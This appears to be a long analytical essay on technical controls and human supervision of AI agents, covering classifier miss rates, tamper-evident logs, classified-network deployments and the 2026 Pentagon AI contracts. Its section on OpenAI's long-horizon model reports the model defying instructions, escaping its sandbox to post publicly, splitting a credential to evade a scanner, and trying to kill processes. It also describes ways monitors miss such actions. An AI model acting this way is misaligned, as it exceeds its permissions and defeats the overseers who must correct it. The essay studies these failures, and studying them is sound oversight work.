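Technical controls can also limit amounts. Anthropic restricts how quickly data can leave its systems, to protect its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If the weights took up a terabyte and the limit were one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy them, which would give staff much longer to notice.

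The main disadvantage of sandboxes is that they restrict the access agents need to be useful. Anthropic describes sandboxes for its coding agent as safe but demanding to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Sandboxes can also fail to contain agents, as when agents that were supposed to be offline attacked Hugging Face.

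Many rules are also impossible to write as permissions. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines the security rules that programmers write in plain English for Claude Code. An automated classifier matched 16.6% of them to a built-in control. But when two people independently labelled a sample of 180 items, only about 35% of the classifier's matches were right, which suggests a true figure nearer 6%. "Never commit secrets", for example, depends on what a file contains, while a permission typically controls which files or commands the agent may use. The agent may still follow such a rule, but it isn't forced to.

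### Automated monitoring of an agent's actions

A monitor checks what an agent is about to do or has just done. In Claude Code's "auto mode", the agent may read files and edit those in its own project without a check. A classifier reviews most other actions before they happen. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade the classifier to allow an action.

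The check has a fast stage that errs on the side of blocking and a slower stage that rechecks whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic published error rates for both.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real cases of overreach missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

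Anthropic later strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety. Anthropic reports that the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks are meant to be difficult, so the figure does not predict how often the classifier fails in ordinary work.

Auto mode did much worse in a test with ambiguous instructions, which besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises. In 128 scenarios, such as cleaning up old branches of a project, the agent could easily go beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 unauthorised actions, or 81%, and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones. Only 160 of the 253 actions reached the classifier. The error rates that besthub.dev gives imply that about 51 of the 115 misses never reached it, so a better classifier would not have caught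 them. These were presumably actions, such as edits to project files, that auto mode allows without a check.

It can be hard to tell which control deserves the credit when several work together. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tried to hijack coding agents with hostile instructions hidden in web pages and other material. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the models' own training did nearly all the work. The equivalent monitor for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made more difference, cutting successful attacks from 19% to about 6%. (OpenAI has since updated that monitor.)

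People and agents can both evade monitoring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the company's internal monitoring caught the model trying to bypass safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. At a million completions a day, that could still be dozens of attempts. The monitoring found no cases of the model evading oversight, but it would be likely to miss a successful evasion.

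### Tamper-resistant logs

Anyone with enough access can edit an ordinary log, including an agent that has gained administrator rights. One protection is to send each record immediately to a separate system that accepts new entries but refuses to change or delete old ones. Another is to link the records mathematically. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and in practice any change to the data changes the code. If $r_i$ is the $i$-th record, the system computes

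$$h_i = H(r_i, h_{i-1})$$

so each code depends on the record and on the code before it. If someone alters record 500, its code and every later one change. An inspector who kept a copy of the latest code can then see that someone has interfered. The copy has to be out of the log owner's reach, because an owner who controls everything can alter a record and recompute the whole chain.

These logs cannot stop an action, and they preserve evidence only of what was recorded. By default, auto mode therefore blocks agents from disabling logging. Logs can also record what supervisors do, so that someone who approved a forbidden search cannot later deny the approval. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) examines human oversight using a standard list of threats that includes this kind of denial, known as repudiation.

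### The same query on the same records

Suppose the analyst has legal authority to search a set of phone records until midnight on Tuesday. On Tuesday afternoon she asks the system which phones were near a certain address and whom their owners met afterwards. On Wednesday morning she sends an identically worded query about the same records, but this search is unlawful because her authority has expired.

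A classifier that reads only this text cannot separate the two. Whatever its threshold, it is just as likely to flag the lawful search as the unlawful one:

$$P(\text{flag} \mid \text{lawful}) = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{unlawful})$$

If the input to a technical control contains no information about whether a search is lawful, a control that catches 90% of the unlawful searches also blocks 90% of the lawful ones. More training would not help, because it can't supply the missing information.

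Developers can sometimes supply the missing fact. Anthropic found that the same command to upload code could be routine if the destination repository was private but a leak if it was public, so auto mode now checks the destination first. An agency could attach an expiry date to the records and have software close them at midnight on Tuesday, which would be more reliable than expecting a supervisor to remember the date.

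Software can check whether an authorization has expired more easily than it can check the purpose of a search. If an analyst searches for her former husband's address, the search may be forbidden even while the authorization is valid. A supervisor could ask which case the search belongs to and check her answer with whoever assigned the case. She might lie, but it is easier to disprove a false story about a named case than to show that an unexplained query was improper. The software also depends on whoever enters the expiry date. If that is the agency whose conduct is in doubt, it can defeat the control by entering a false date.

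### Strengths and weaknesses against the three dangers

| | Technical controls | People | Where the difference matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every action on the routes they check | A sample, or the cases that software selects | Rare forbidden uses |
| Speed | Usually seconds | Minutes to days | Agents acting outside their instructions |
| Knowledge of context | Only the facts that someone supplies | Can ask questions and consult contracts | Forbidden use |
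| Consistency | Steady all day, but with the same blind spots everywhere | Varies with tiredness, skill and the rarity of problems | Agents acting outside their instructions |
| Resistance to deception | Unusual wording can fool them | Lies, threats and bribes can influence them | Forbidden use |
| Cost | Extra computing | Wages for every minute of checking | Any system with heavy traffic |

Most of these controls do little against model errors. Permissions and misuse classifiers don't help determine whether a scan shows a bleed. A second diagnostic model could check the scan, but it might miss the same bleed if it was trained on similar data. A radiologist can judge the scan itself, although automation bias may lead her to accept the first model's answer.

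Technical controls work best against an agent acting outside its instructions, because many such actions can be recognised from the command and happen too quickly for a person to stop. The controls work less well in cases that depend on what the user meant, as the 17% and 81% miss rates both suggest.

Whether supervision or a technical control works better against forbidden use by an authorised person depends mostly on the type of use. A classifier can recognise a request for help with a nerve agent, but an unlawful search may look the same as a lawful one. The person misusing the system may also have influence over its supervisors. Ditz and colleagues warn that human oversight creates new targets for attackers, who can use coercion, bribery or dishonest insiders. A classifier avoids some of this risk, but an attacker could still bribe the employee who grants exemptions from it.

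### Reviewing a classifier's alerts

Suppose an organisation receives a million requests a day, of which ten are forbidden, and has people review the requests that a classifier flags. Suppose also that the classifier flags 90% of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, and that a person spends five minutes on each alert.

The classifier then produces 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, and the daily review time is

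$$\frac{(9 + 1{,}000) \times 5 \text{ minutes}}{60} \approx 84 \text{ hours}$$

Doing this seven days a week would take about 15 full-time reviewers, whereas reading every request at the same speed would take more than 83,000 hours a day. The table shows how improving the software changes the workload.

| Arrangement | Forbidden requests that reach a person | False alerts | Hours of review a day |
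|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flags 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 84 |
| Wrongly flags 0.05% | 9 | 500 | 42 |
| Wrongly flags 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 9 |
| Wrongly flags 0.1%, then a second automated check | 8.1 | 50 | 5 |

The second check in the last row removes 95% of the false alerts and keeps 90% of the true ones. These figures are also assumptions, but they are close to Anthropic's measurements of the slower stage it added to auto mode. That stage removed about 95% of the wrongful blocks and kept 89% of the correct blocks in real cases of overreach.

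The second check would let one person do the day's review, but it would also miss almost one more forbidden request a day. The organisation may still stop more misuse overall, because people miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare, and the check raises the share of alerts that are real from one in 112 to one in seven. If reviewers recognise half of the nine true alerts without the check, they stop 4.5 forbidden requests. With the check, 8.1 true alerts remain, and reviewers would stop more than 4.5 requests if they recognised at least 56% of them.

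The organisation could also block everything the classifier flags, without using reviewers. This would stop nine of the ten forbidden requests immediately, but about 1,000 legitimate users a day would be blocked with nobody to appeal to. That may be acceptable for a public chatbot, since most people can rephrase a question, but it is less so when a doctor is blocked while a patient is waiting. Blocking single requests also leaves the sender free to try again until someone suspends the account.

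### OpenAI's long-horizon model

In 2026, OpenAI withdrew a model that some of its employees had begun using, and later restored access with a combination of controls and supervision. The model could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

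In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat service. The contest's instructions asked for submissions on GitHub, which is public, and the model followed those instead. After about an hour, it found a weakness in its sandbox and posted the result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in theirs.

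In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting a credential in its command, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled it later. Each step could look acceptable alone. The model wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. A person or monitor reading the whole session could have caught the evasion.

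OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and trained the model to retain its instructions over long sessions. It also gave users a better view of what the model had done and added a monitor that reviews the entire sequence of actions. When the monitor detects a possible attempt to get round a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue.

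OpenAI then replayed a small set of earlier situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that everything they missed was low severity, but it gives no numbers. The severity ratings are also questionable, because in one missed case the model issued a command to end every process it could on a shared computing system, and the command had no effect only because it timed out.

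By July 20, several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious attempts to get round the safeguards. This is encouraging, but the evidence covers only internal use of one model.

The arrangement addresses two of the four conditions well. The monitor follows the whole session, so the user does not have to, and the automatic pause gives the user time to decide. The user's judgement is still a weak point, because the user wants the task finished and may treat the alert as a false alarm. OpenAI did not publish how often users let a paused session continue, or how often they were right to do so.

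### Whether either is enough alone

Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands gives some support to the claim that supervision adds nothing once controls are good. Paid testers refused 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers seem to have struggled with the same commands that auto mode missed, since they would have refused about 16 of the 116 if the two had made their mistakes independently.

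Real sessions showed a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged for review in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

This is good evidence against asking ordinary users to approve one command after another, but much weaker evidence against other forms of supervision. The commands in the experiment were obviously dangerous, so the testers did not need the kind of knowledge that would distinguish the analyst's two searches. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. People also have to find problems that nobody has built a control for. OpenAI's existing tests had missed the long-horizon model's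 behaviour, but limited, monitored use revealed it.

Technical controls that act without waiting for a person still have value without supervision. An agent that lacks permission to delete data can't delete it, whether or not anyone is watching. If auto mode blocks an agent three times in a row or 20 times in a session, it hands control back to the user. If no user is present, it ends the process, so the task fails safely.

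The claim is much closer to the truth for controls that only produce information. An alert that nobody answers prevents nothing, and an unread log is useful only if someone later investigates. Even controls that block attacks need people to maintain them, because attackers keep finding new methods. Anthropic aims to strengthen its classifiers within days to weeks of discovering a jailbreak, which it can do only if its staff learn that the jailbreak exists.

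## What classified and air-gapped networks take away

A classified network restricts who may access an AI system and what information may leave it. These restrictions are meant to keep secrets from foreign governments, but they also stop a developer from seeing how its customers use its model. Following one request through a commercial service and then through a classified network shows what the developer loses.

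### A request on a commercial service

Suppose an employee of a marketing company uploads phone-location records to a commercial AI service and asks which of the phones' owners belong to the same social circles. The request and the name of the account that sent it travel over the internet to servers that the developer runs or rents. A classifier can block the request before the model answers, or stop the answer partway through.

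In open settings, the developer keeps a record of conversations for some time. If its software flags one, staff can read it, check the account's recent requests, and ask the customer for an explanation. They can also suspend the account within minutes, train a better classifier on the case and deploy it within days, or withdraw the model from every user.

Some commercial customers already remove part of the developer's ability to review how its model is used. A business can negotiate terms under which the developer deletes its records at once, or it can use the model through another company's cloud, where the developer may not see the requests. But the developer decides whether to offer these options and can stop offering them.

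### The same request on a classified network

The analyst in the opening case sends much the same request on a secret network. Anthropic's lawsuit against the Department of War made public details of how this works for one model, Claude Gov, which Anthropic made for national security customers. The facts below come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which treats them as undisputed.

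1. **Delivery.** Anthropic hands the model to the department or to a main contractor. It can still shape the model's behaviour up to this point, through training.
2. **Testing.** Cloud providers and the department test the model with prompts that resemble real work. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, but it responds to feedback.
3. **The request.** The analyst types her question. Anthropic cannot view it.
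4. **Monitoring.** A limited monitor gives the prompt a risk score and records the score. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores.
5. **The answer.** The model answers or refuses. Its training is the only one of Anthropic's technical controls that can still affect the result.
6. **Afterwards.** Anthropic cannot alter the running model or shut it down. To change the model's behaviour, it has to train a new one, which goes through testing again before it replaces the old one.

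Trained refusals are unlikely to stop this request. The usage policy for the department's contractors allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, and the model cannot distinguish foreigners' records from Americans'. The policy also prohibited mass surveillance of Americans, but the court found that this was a purely contractual limit that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

The fourth step could still be useful to the agency's own staff. If they read the risk scores every morning, a high score could lead them to the analyst within a day. But the court order does not identify anyone who reads the scores.

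### Three kinds of restricted hosting

"Classified network" covers several arrangements. In a classified cloud, a company such as Amazon or Microsoft runs data centres for the government that are cut off from the public internet, and the company's cleared staff maintain them. An isolated on-site installation is a set of servers in the customer's building, which the customer's staff or a contractor maintains. A model can also run on a device in the field, such as a drone or a soldier's laptop, that may go days without any connection.

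The table shows who can usually do what, although a contract can change any of these entries.

| | Commercial service | Classified cloud | Isolated on-site installation | Device in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See requests | The developer, as they arrive | Cleared people whom the customer admits | People whom the customer admits to the building | The operator |
| Keep the logs | The developer | The customer or its contractor | The customer | The device, until someone collects it |
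| Update the controls | The developer, within days | The contractor, after transfer and testing | The customer's staff, often from a disk | Whoever next has the device |
| Switch the system off | The developer | The customer or its contractor | The customer | The operator, if the controls still work |

The developer loses the most between the first two columns, while the later columns matter more to the customer's own supervisors. An officer at headquarters can read the logs of a classified cloud every day, but if an enemy shoots down a drone, she may never learn what the model on it did.

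Isolation also has advantages. OpenAI's agents could attack Hugging Face only because they found a way onto the internet, and an air gap makes that much harder. It also protects the customer from interference by the developer. But an agent on an air-gapped network can still delete or steal what is there, and fewer people outside will notice.

### What Anthropic told the courts

The extent of Anthropic's access became a legal question in March 2026. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In a memorandum giving the government's reasons, Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, wrote that Anthropic could try to disable the model or change its behaviour during military operations, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

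Thiyagu Ramasamy, who leads Anthropic's public-sector business, denied this in a sworn declaration. He wrote that Anthropic has no back door or remote "kill switch" and that its staff cannot log in to a department system to modify a model, according to AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). Anthropic's lawyers made a broader claim in the company's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with a federal appeals court on April 22. They wrote that once the department deploys Claude in a classified environment, Anthropic cannot access it, see how people use it, or operate any classifier or other monitoring system there.

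Government lawyers continued to argue that Anthropic could manipulate its models to undermine the military's use of classified systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But in the California case they backed away from the claim that the company has backdoor access. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic has no such access. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

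Anthropic had a strong interest in showing that it had little access, so its statements warrant some caution. But the department had strong reason to contradict them and was in a good position to do so, because it and its contractors run the systems. It offered the court no evidence that Anthropic had a technical way to get in.

The company's defence is awkward for its own red lines. The facts that show it could not sabotage the model also show that it could not detect a forbidden use. Anthropic would have to rely on the department to keep its word, or on someone to report a breach. (Other developers' terms differ: OpenAI claims that it can verify use independently, while Google has no veto over lawful uses.)

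Anthropic lost the parallel case in Washington, which concerns a different statute. On September 25, the appeals court upheld the designation two to one. The majority decided that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude, in the statute's sense, when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, whatever its motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The majority had "no quarrel" with the California decision, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought a supplier that openly enforces its own limits does not pose the kind of risk the statute covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

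The majority's reasoning also affects developers other than Anthropic. Of the controls a developer has, trained refusals hold up best when a model moves to a classified network, and the department may now exclude a supplier because of them. A developer that wants the contract therefore has a reason to train fewer refusals into its model.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government opposed the request on November 18. The court had not decided by November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings in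 favour of the executive since 2018.

### A conflicting account of Anthropic's access

*A Tale of Three Contracts* (thezvi, 2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, described a much more closely supervised system. By his account, Claude Gov had external classifiers that could block a request or flag it for later analysis, and Anthropic had forward-deployed engineers who helped with the deployment and "were able to monitor queries". He did not know whether the contract guaranteed this or the department simply allowed it. He wrote in early March, before the court filings, and relied on public and private sources that he did not fully identify.

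The two accounts of the engineers are partly compatible. Anthropic's statements are mostly about what the company can do from its own offices. A cleared engineer sitting beside the customer's staff could, with their permission, see a query on their screen even though the company has no remote connection. The brief confirms that Anthropic held personnel clearances, and it denies that the company has "direct visibility" into use, which does not rule out indirect visibility.

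Timing could also explain some of the difference. The brief describes "existing arrangements" in April, after the relationship had broken down. Engineers who had helped install the model may have left by then. Or Mowshowitz and the court may be describing different installations, since Claude reached the department through more than one contract.

The accounts of the classifiers are harder to reconcile. A monitor's ability to block a request depends on the software, so putting an engineer on site would not change it. The court found that Claude Gov's monitor cannot intervene. Mowshowitz's sources may have confused that monitor with the commercial model's classifiers or with the model's own refusals. The court's finding deserves more weight here because it rests on sworn evidence that the opposing side did not dispute.

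Neither account establishes whether an Anthropic engineer ever read the department's queries as a safeguard rather than to fix a fault. It is also unclear how many such engineers there were, which projects they could enter, and what they could have done if they had seen a forbidden use.

### Who can be cleared, and how long it takes

If remote access is impossible, a developer that wants to supervise its system has to send people with security clearances. Only US citizens can hold a clearance, with rare, limited exceptions. An agency or a cleared company has to sponsor the application, and investigators then examine matters such as debts, drug use and foreign relatives. These requirements exclude many employees of AI companies, which recruit heavily from abroad.

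The company also needs its own clearance, and Anthropic's took 18 months of vetting. For individuals, the average Top Secret case took roughly eight months in early 2025, according to figures from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most federal background checks. A 2004 law set a target of 60 days on average for the fastest 90% of cases.

Waiting times like these affect even a small team. Suppose that a developer needs ten cleared engineers and that each stays for two years. Five leave every year, so with an eight-month wait the developer must always have three or four replacements in the process:

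$$5 \text{ a year} \times \frac{8}{12} \text{ of a year} \approx 3.3$$

Ten engineers can keep only two posts staffed day and night, because each post takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week. A developer could hire from the around four million Americans who have some level of clearance. But few of them are likely to know how a frontier model behaves, and AI companies are competing with defence contractors for those who do.

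### Limits on people who have clearance

To see classified information, an engineer must have a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. Executive Order 13526, which governs such information, defines a need to know as a determination within the executive branch that a person requires specific information to perform or assist in "a lawful and authorized governmental function".

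This is a serious obstacle for a developer's supervisor. Repairing the model clearly assists the agency, but checking whether the agency has crossed a private company's red line may not count as a governmental function unless a contract makes it one. The people who decide whether she may look also belong to the government whose conduct she wants to check.

Secret work is often divided into compartments, each with its own list of people allowed access. If an agency uses the model in 50 compartmented projects and each of the developer's ten engineers has access to three different ones, they can see at most 30 projects. If forbidden use is equally likely in every project, $p_{see}$ is at most 60%, even if the engineers read every record they can access. An official who wanted to hide forbidden use would choose one of the 20 projects they can't see.

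Much of the most sensitive work takes place in secure rooms, and people must leave their phones and personal computers outside. Suppose an engineer in such a room sees an agent ignore an instruction in a way she has never seen before. On a commercial service, she would send the transcript to the colleagues who trained the model. Here, her notes may be classified, and she can discuss them only with people who have the clearance and the need to know, who may not include the colleague who could explain the behaviour.

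She can ask officials to approve a version without the secret details, but approval takes time, and those details might be what made the case informative. She also has to submit anything about her work for review before publishing it, even years after leaving the job.

### How a supervisor can report misuse

A supervisor who believes she has found illegal surveillance can still lawfully report it, but only to someone authorised to receive the information. Officials cannot legally use classification to conceal a crime, yet she may not release the information herself merely because she thinks they have.

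The most obvious person to report to is an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and misconduct inside a department. Federal law protects employees of defence contractors from reprisals if they tell an inspector general or a member of Congress about gross mismanagement, an abuse of authority or a violation of law related to a contract. Under separate rules for contractors who work for intelligence agencies, an employee can report an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees of Congress.

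A twenty-one-day process is too slow to stop the analyst's search, but it could stop a surveillance programme that would otherwise run for years. Inspectors general also have access to records that the developer will never see.

A more basic gap is that these channels exist mainly for reporting breaches of the law. A difference of opinion about public policy does not count as an "urgent concern". If the agency bought the phone records legally and may legally search them, a search that crosses the developer's red line might not qualify. She could tell her employer that the contract may have been breached, if she can do so without revealing secrets, and the company could complain to the department or refuse to renew the contract.

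Such complaints carry a risk for the company. In his memorandum, Michael held it against Anthropic that its leaders had questioned the use of their technology in an active operation. He later said he was referring to a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software supplier. The record does not show whether the executive doubted the model's abilities or the morality of the operation. Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. An engineer who knows this history might well hesitate to ask a question.

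### Microsoft's digital escorts

People with the right clearance can also lack the skill to supervise. In July 2025, the news organisation ProPublica reported in *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* that Microsoft was using engineers in China and elsewhere to help maintain the department's cloud systems. These systems held sensitive military information just below the classified level.

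Government rules did not let these engineers handle the data, so Microsoft put a person between them and the system. It had devised this arrangement about a decade earlier, when it was trying to win federal cloud business with a largely global workforce. The work went roughly as follows:

1. An engineer abroad opened a ticket for a repair.
2. A US-based "digital escort" with a security clearance accepted it, and the two met in an online call.
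3. The engineer sent the escort the commands for the repair.
4. The escort entered the commands into the government system.

This is a very strong form of prior approval, because no command could run until the escort typed or pasted it in. The escort saw every command, had all the time she needed and could presumably refuse. Workload does not seem to have been the problem either. One contractor's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of exchanges a month with engineers in China, or perhaps ten or twenty per escort.

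The arrangement failed because the escorts could not judge whether the engineers' work was safe. Many were former military personnel with little programming experience, and one job advertisement offered pay from $18 an hour. A current escort told ProPublica that the team trusted the engineers not to be malicious but could not really tell. A former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system said that if a script with a name suggesting it repaired servers did something harmful instead, the escorts would have no idea.

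In the earlier formula, $p_{see}$ and $p_{time}$ were close to 1, but $p_{judge}$ was probably close to 0 for any attack by a competent engineer. The escorts could have stopped a clumsy attack, such as a command to delete everything. The case shows that the safeguard was weak, but ProPublica did not identify an engineer who had abused the system.

Microsoft replied that it followed government requirements and that its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems. It said escorts received training on protecting sensitive data and on the commands they used, and that an internal review process called Lockbox checked requests for safety. The main worry, however, was indirect access, because an engineer whose commands an escort enters without understanding them has much the same power as one who types them personally. Lockbox could have made up for the escorts' lack of skill,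 but Microsoft declined to explain how it worked.

The department's knowledge of the programme was incomplete. A former chief information officer told ProPublica that he had not known about it and probably should have. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs many of the military's networks, at first could not find anyone who knew about it, but later confirmed that escorts worked in some unclassified environments. ProPublica later reported that a security plan Microsoft had given the department mentioned escorted access but not engineers in China.

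Three days after the first article, Microsoft announced that engineers in China would no longer support the department's cloud systems, and Hegseth ordered a two-week review. In August he sent the company a letter of concern about a breach of trust, demanded that it pay for an outside audit, and opened a separate investigation. The department then changed its cloud rules to bar staff in adversary countries and to require escorts with technical expertise in the work they oversee. In December, Congress also banned access from China and certain other countries.

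The ban removed the engineers who worried people most, but an escort who cannot read a script still cannot check one written by an engineer in a friendly country. The requirement that escorts have technical expertise addresses that problem directly. It will also be expensive, because people who can both hold a clearance and understand advanced engineering usually expect more than $18 an hour.

In AI deployments, the developer's engineer can similarly have the skill to understand the agent's commands while only the agency's staff have access. They could work as a pair, with the engineer explaining the commands and an agency employee explaining the project, but only if the agency gives the engineer access.

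### Late updates and missing feedback

A developer that relied on technical controls instead of human supervisors on these networks would still face delays, because the controls also need people and information from outside the network, and isolation delays both.

Consider how long a known weakness stays open. If testers discover $\lambda$ new jailbreaks a month and each repair takes $W$ months to reach the system, the average number of known but unrepaired jailbreaks is

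$$L = \lambda \times W$$

With one discovery a month and a repair time of one week, $L$ is about 0.23, so the system is usually free of known weaknesses. If the repair has to wait three months for transfer, testing and approval, $L$ is 3. Anyone on the network who reads public research on jailbreaks could then choose from three methods that work. (The one-week and three-month figures are assumptions.)

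Separate classifiers are quicker to replace than the model, and OpenAI has promised to keep its classifiers on the department's network up to date. Each new version still has to cross the air gap, and officials have good reason to inspect it first. Skipping the inspection would fix a weakness sooner but could also let in a faulty or tampered update.

A developer also learns less about its model's mistakes. In 2025, an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some legitimate prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic found out and worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem. On a classified network, the company depends on the customer to report such a fault and to describe it without revealing secrets.

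The reports that do come out are likely to be one-sided, because analysts have reason to complain when the model refuses a lawful request and to keep quiet when it answers a forbidden one. A developer that adjusts its controls in response to these reports will tend to loosen them. Anthropic stated that, outside the dispute over usage restrictions, it had received only positive feedback from its government customers, but one would expect the same feedback whether or not anyone had misused the model.

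Classifiers can also be badly tuned for an unfamiliar workplace. A classifier might flag 0.05% of ordinary commercial requests but 2% of requests on a network where analysts write about weapons all day. At 100,000 requests a day, that would raise the number of alerts from 50 to 2,000. If each alert takes five minutes to review, as assumed earlier, reviewing them all would take about 167 hours a day, and the customer would probably raise the threshold or switch the classifier off. The developer could correct the tuning with a sample of real requests, but it cannot get one from a classified network.

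The developer can write artificial requests that imitate an analyst's work, but it has to guess what that work looks like. It would be better for cleared staff to test the classifier inside the network and send out only totals, such as the number of alerts and the share that were real. Officials could release these totals far more easily than the requests themselves. The developer would still have to trust whoever did the counting, and if the agency's own staff decide which alerts were real, they could record the analyst's search as a false alarm.

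## The military AI agreements of 2026

OpenAI claims to have kept more control than this. Under its agreement with the Department of War, it runs its own classifiers on the classified network and has security-cleared employees "in the loop". If those employees can enforce the company's red lines, a developer's staff can supervise a deployed system effectively even where almost no outsider can observe it.

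### From "all lawful purposes" to a deal

By early 2026, the Pentagon wanted AI developers to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes". xAI agreed, but Anthropic refused because some uses that cross its red lines on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons may be legal. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic rejected what the Pentagon called its "best and final" offer shortly before a February 27 deadline.

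Defence officials said they had no intention of conducting mass surveillance. According to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026), they mainly objected to a private company dictating how the government could use AI. They also worried that Anthropic might question the use of its technology at critical moments, but Anthropic denied that it would.

OpenAI began negotiating on Wednesday of that week and signed on Friday, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi. The same Friday, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

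### What OpenAI published

OpenAI published excerpts from the contract and its own account of how the arrangement would work. It listed three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens. It described four protections:

- **Cloud-only hosting.** The models run in data centres and not on devices in the field, such as drones.
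- **A safety stack.** OpenAI decides which technical controls to use, and it runs and updates the classifiers. It claims that this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses the red lines.
- **Contract terms.** The department may use the system for all lawful purposes, subject to limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, may not use the system without a new agreement.
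- **Cleared staff.** Forward-deployed engineers help the government, and safety and alignment researchers, who study whether models behave as intended, are "in the loop".

This agreement would not cover the analyst in the opening case if she worked for an intelligence agency, but her request could reach OpenAI's model if she worked elsewhere in the department.

"In the loop" could mean anything from approving every request to attending a monthly meeting. Before the deal, an unnamed source told Axios that OpenAI wanted cleared researchers who could track how the government used the technology and advise it on risks. This negotiating aim covered later review and advice, not approval. Altman's announcement went further on one point, saying that OpenAI's engineers would support the models and "ensure their safe use", as reported in Business Standard's *OpenAI signs pact with Pentagon to deploy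 AI models on classified network*. In OpenAI's longer account, the researchers "help improve systems over time" and the company's personnel provide "additional assurance". None of these descriptions includes any authority for OpenAI's staff to stop a use of the models.

OpenAI did not say how many cleared employees there would be or whether they could halt a use. It also did not say whether they would see all of the department's requests, a sample or only summary figures. It named ending the contract as the only response to a breach.

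Some of these details may be secret, and others may not have been settled yet. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* reports that on March 4 Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's work on US national security policy, said the safeguard terms "are still being negotiated". OpenAI and the Pentagon had a three-month implementation period to settle matters such as the technical safety mechanisms. OpenAI had therefore publicly expressed confidence that its protections would hold before it had finished negotiating them.

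### Whether several imperfect safeguards are enough

OpenAI's main argument is that it does not rely on any one protection. Suppose that three safeguards each miss 30% of forbidden uses. If each misses different ones at random, only 2.7% get past all three. But some uses may get past every safeguard for the same reason, for example because only the customer knows whose records it is searching. Let $c$ be the share of forbidden uses that no safeguard can recognise, and let $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ be the miss rates for the rest. The share that gets through is

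$$c + (1-c) \times m_1 \times m_2 \times m_3$$

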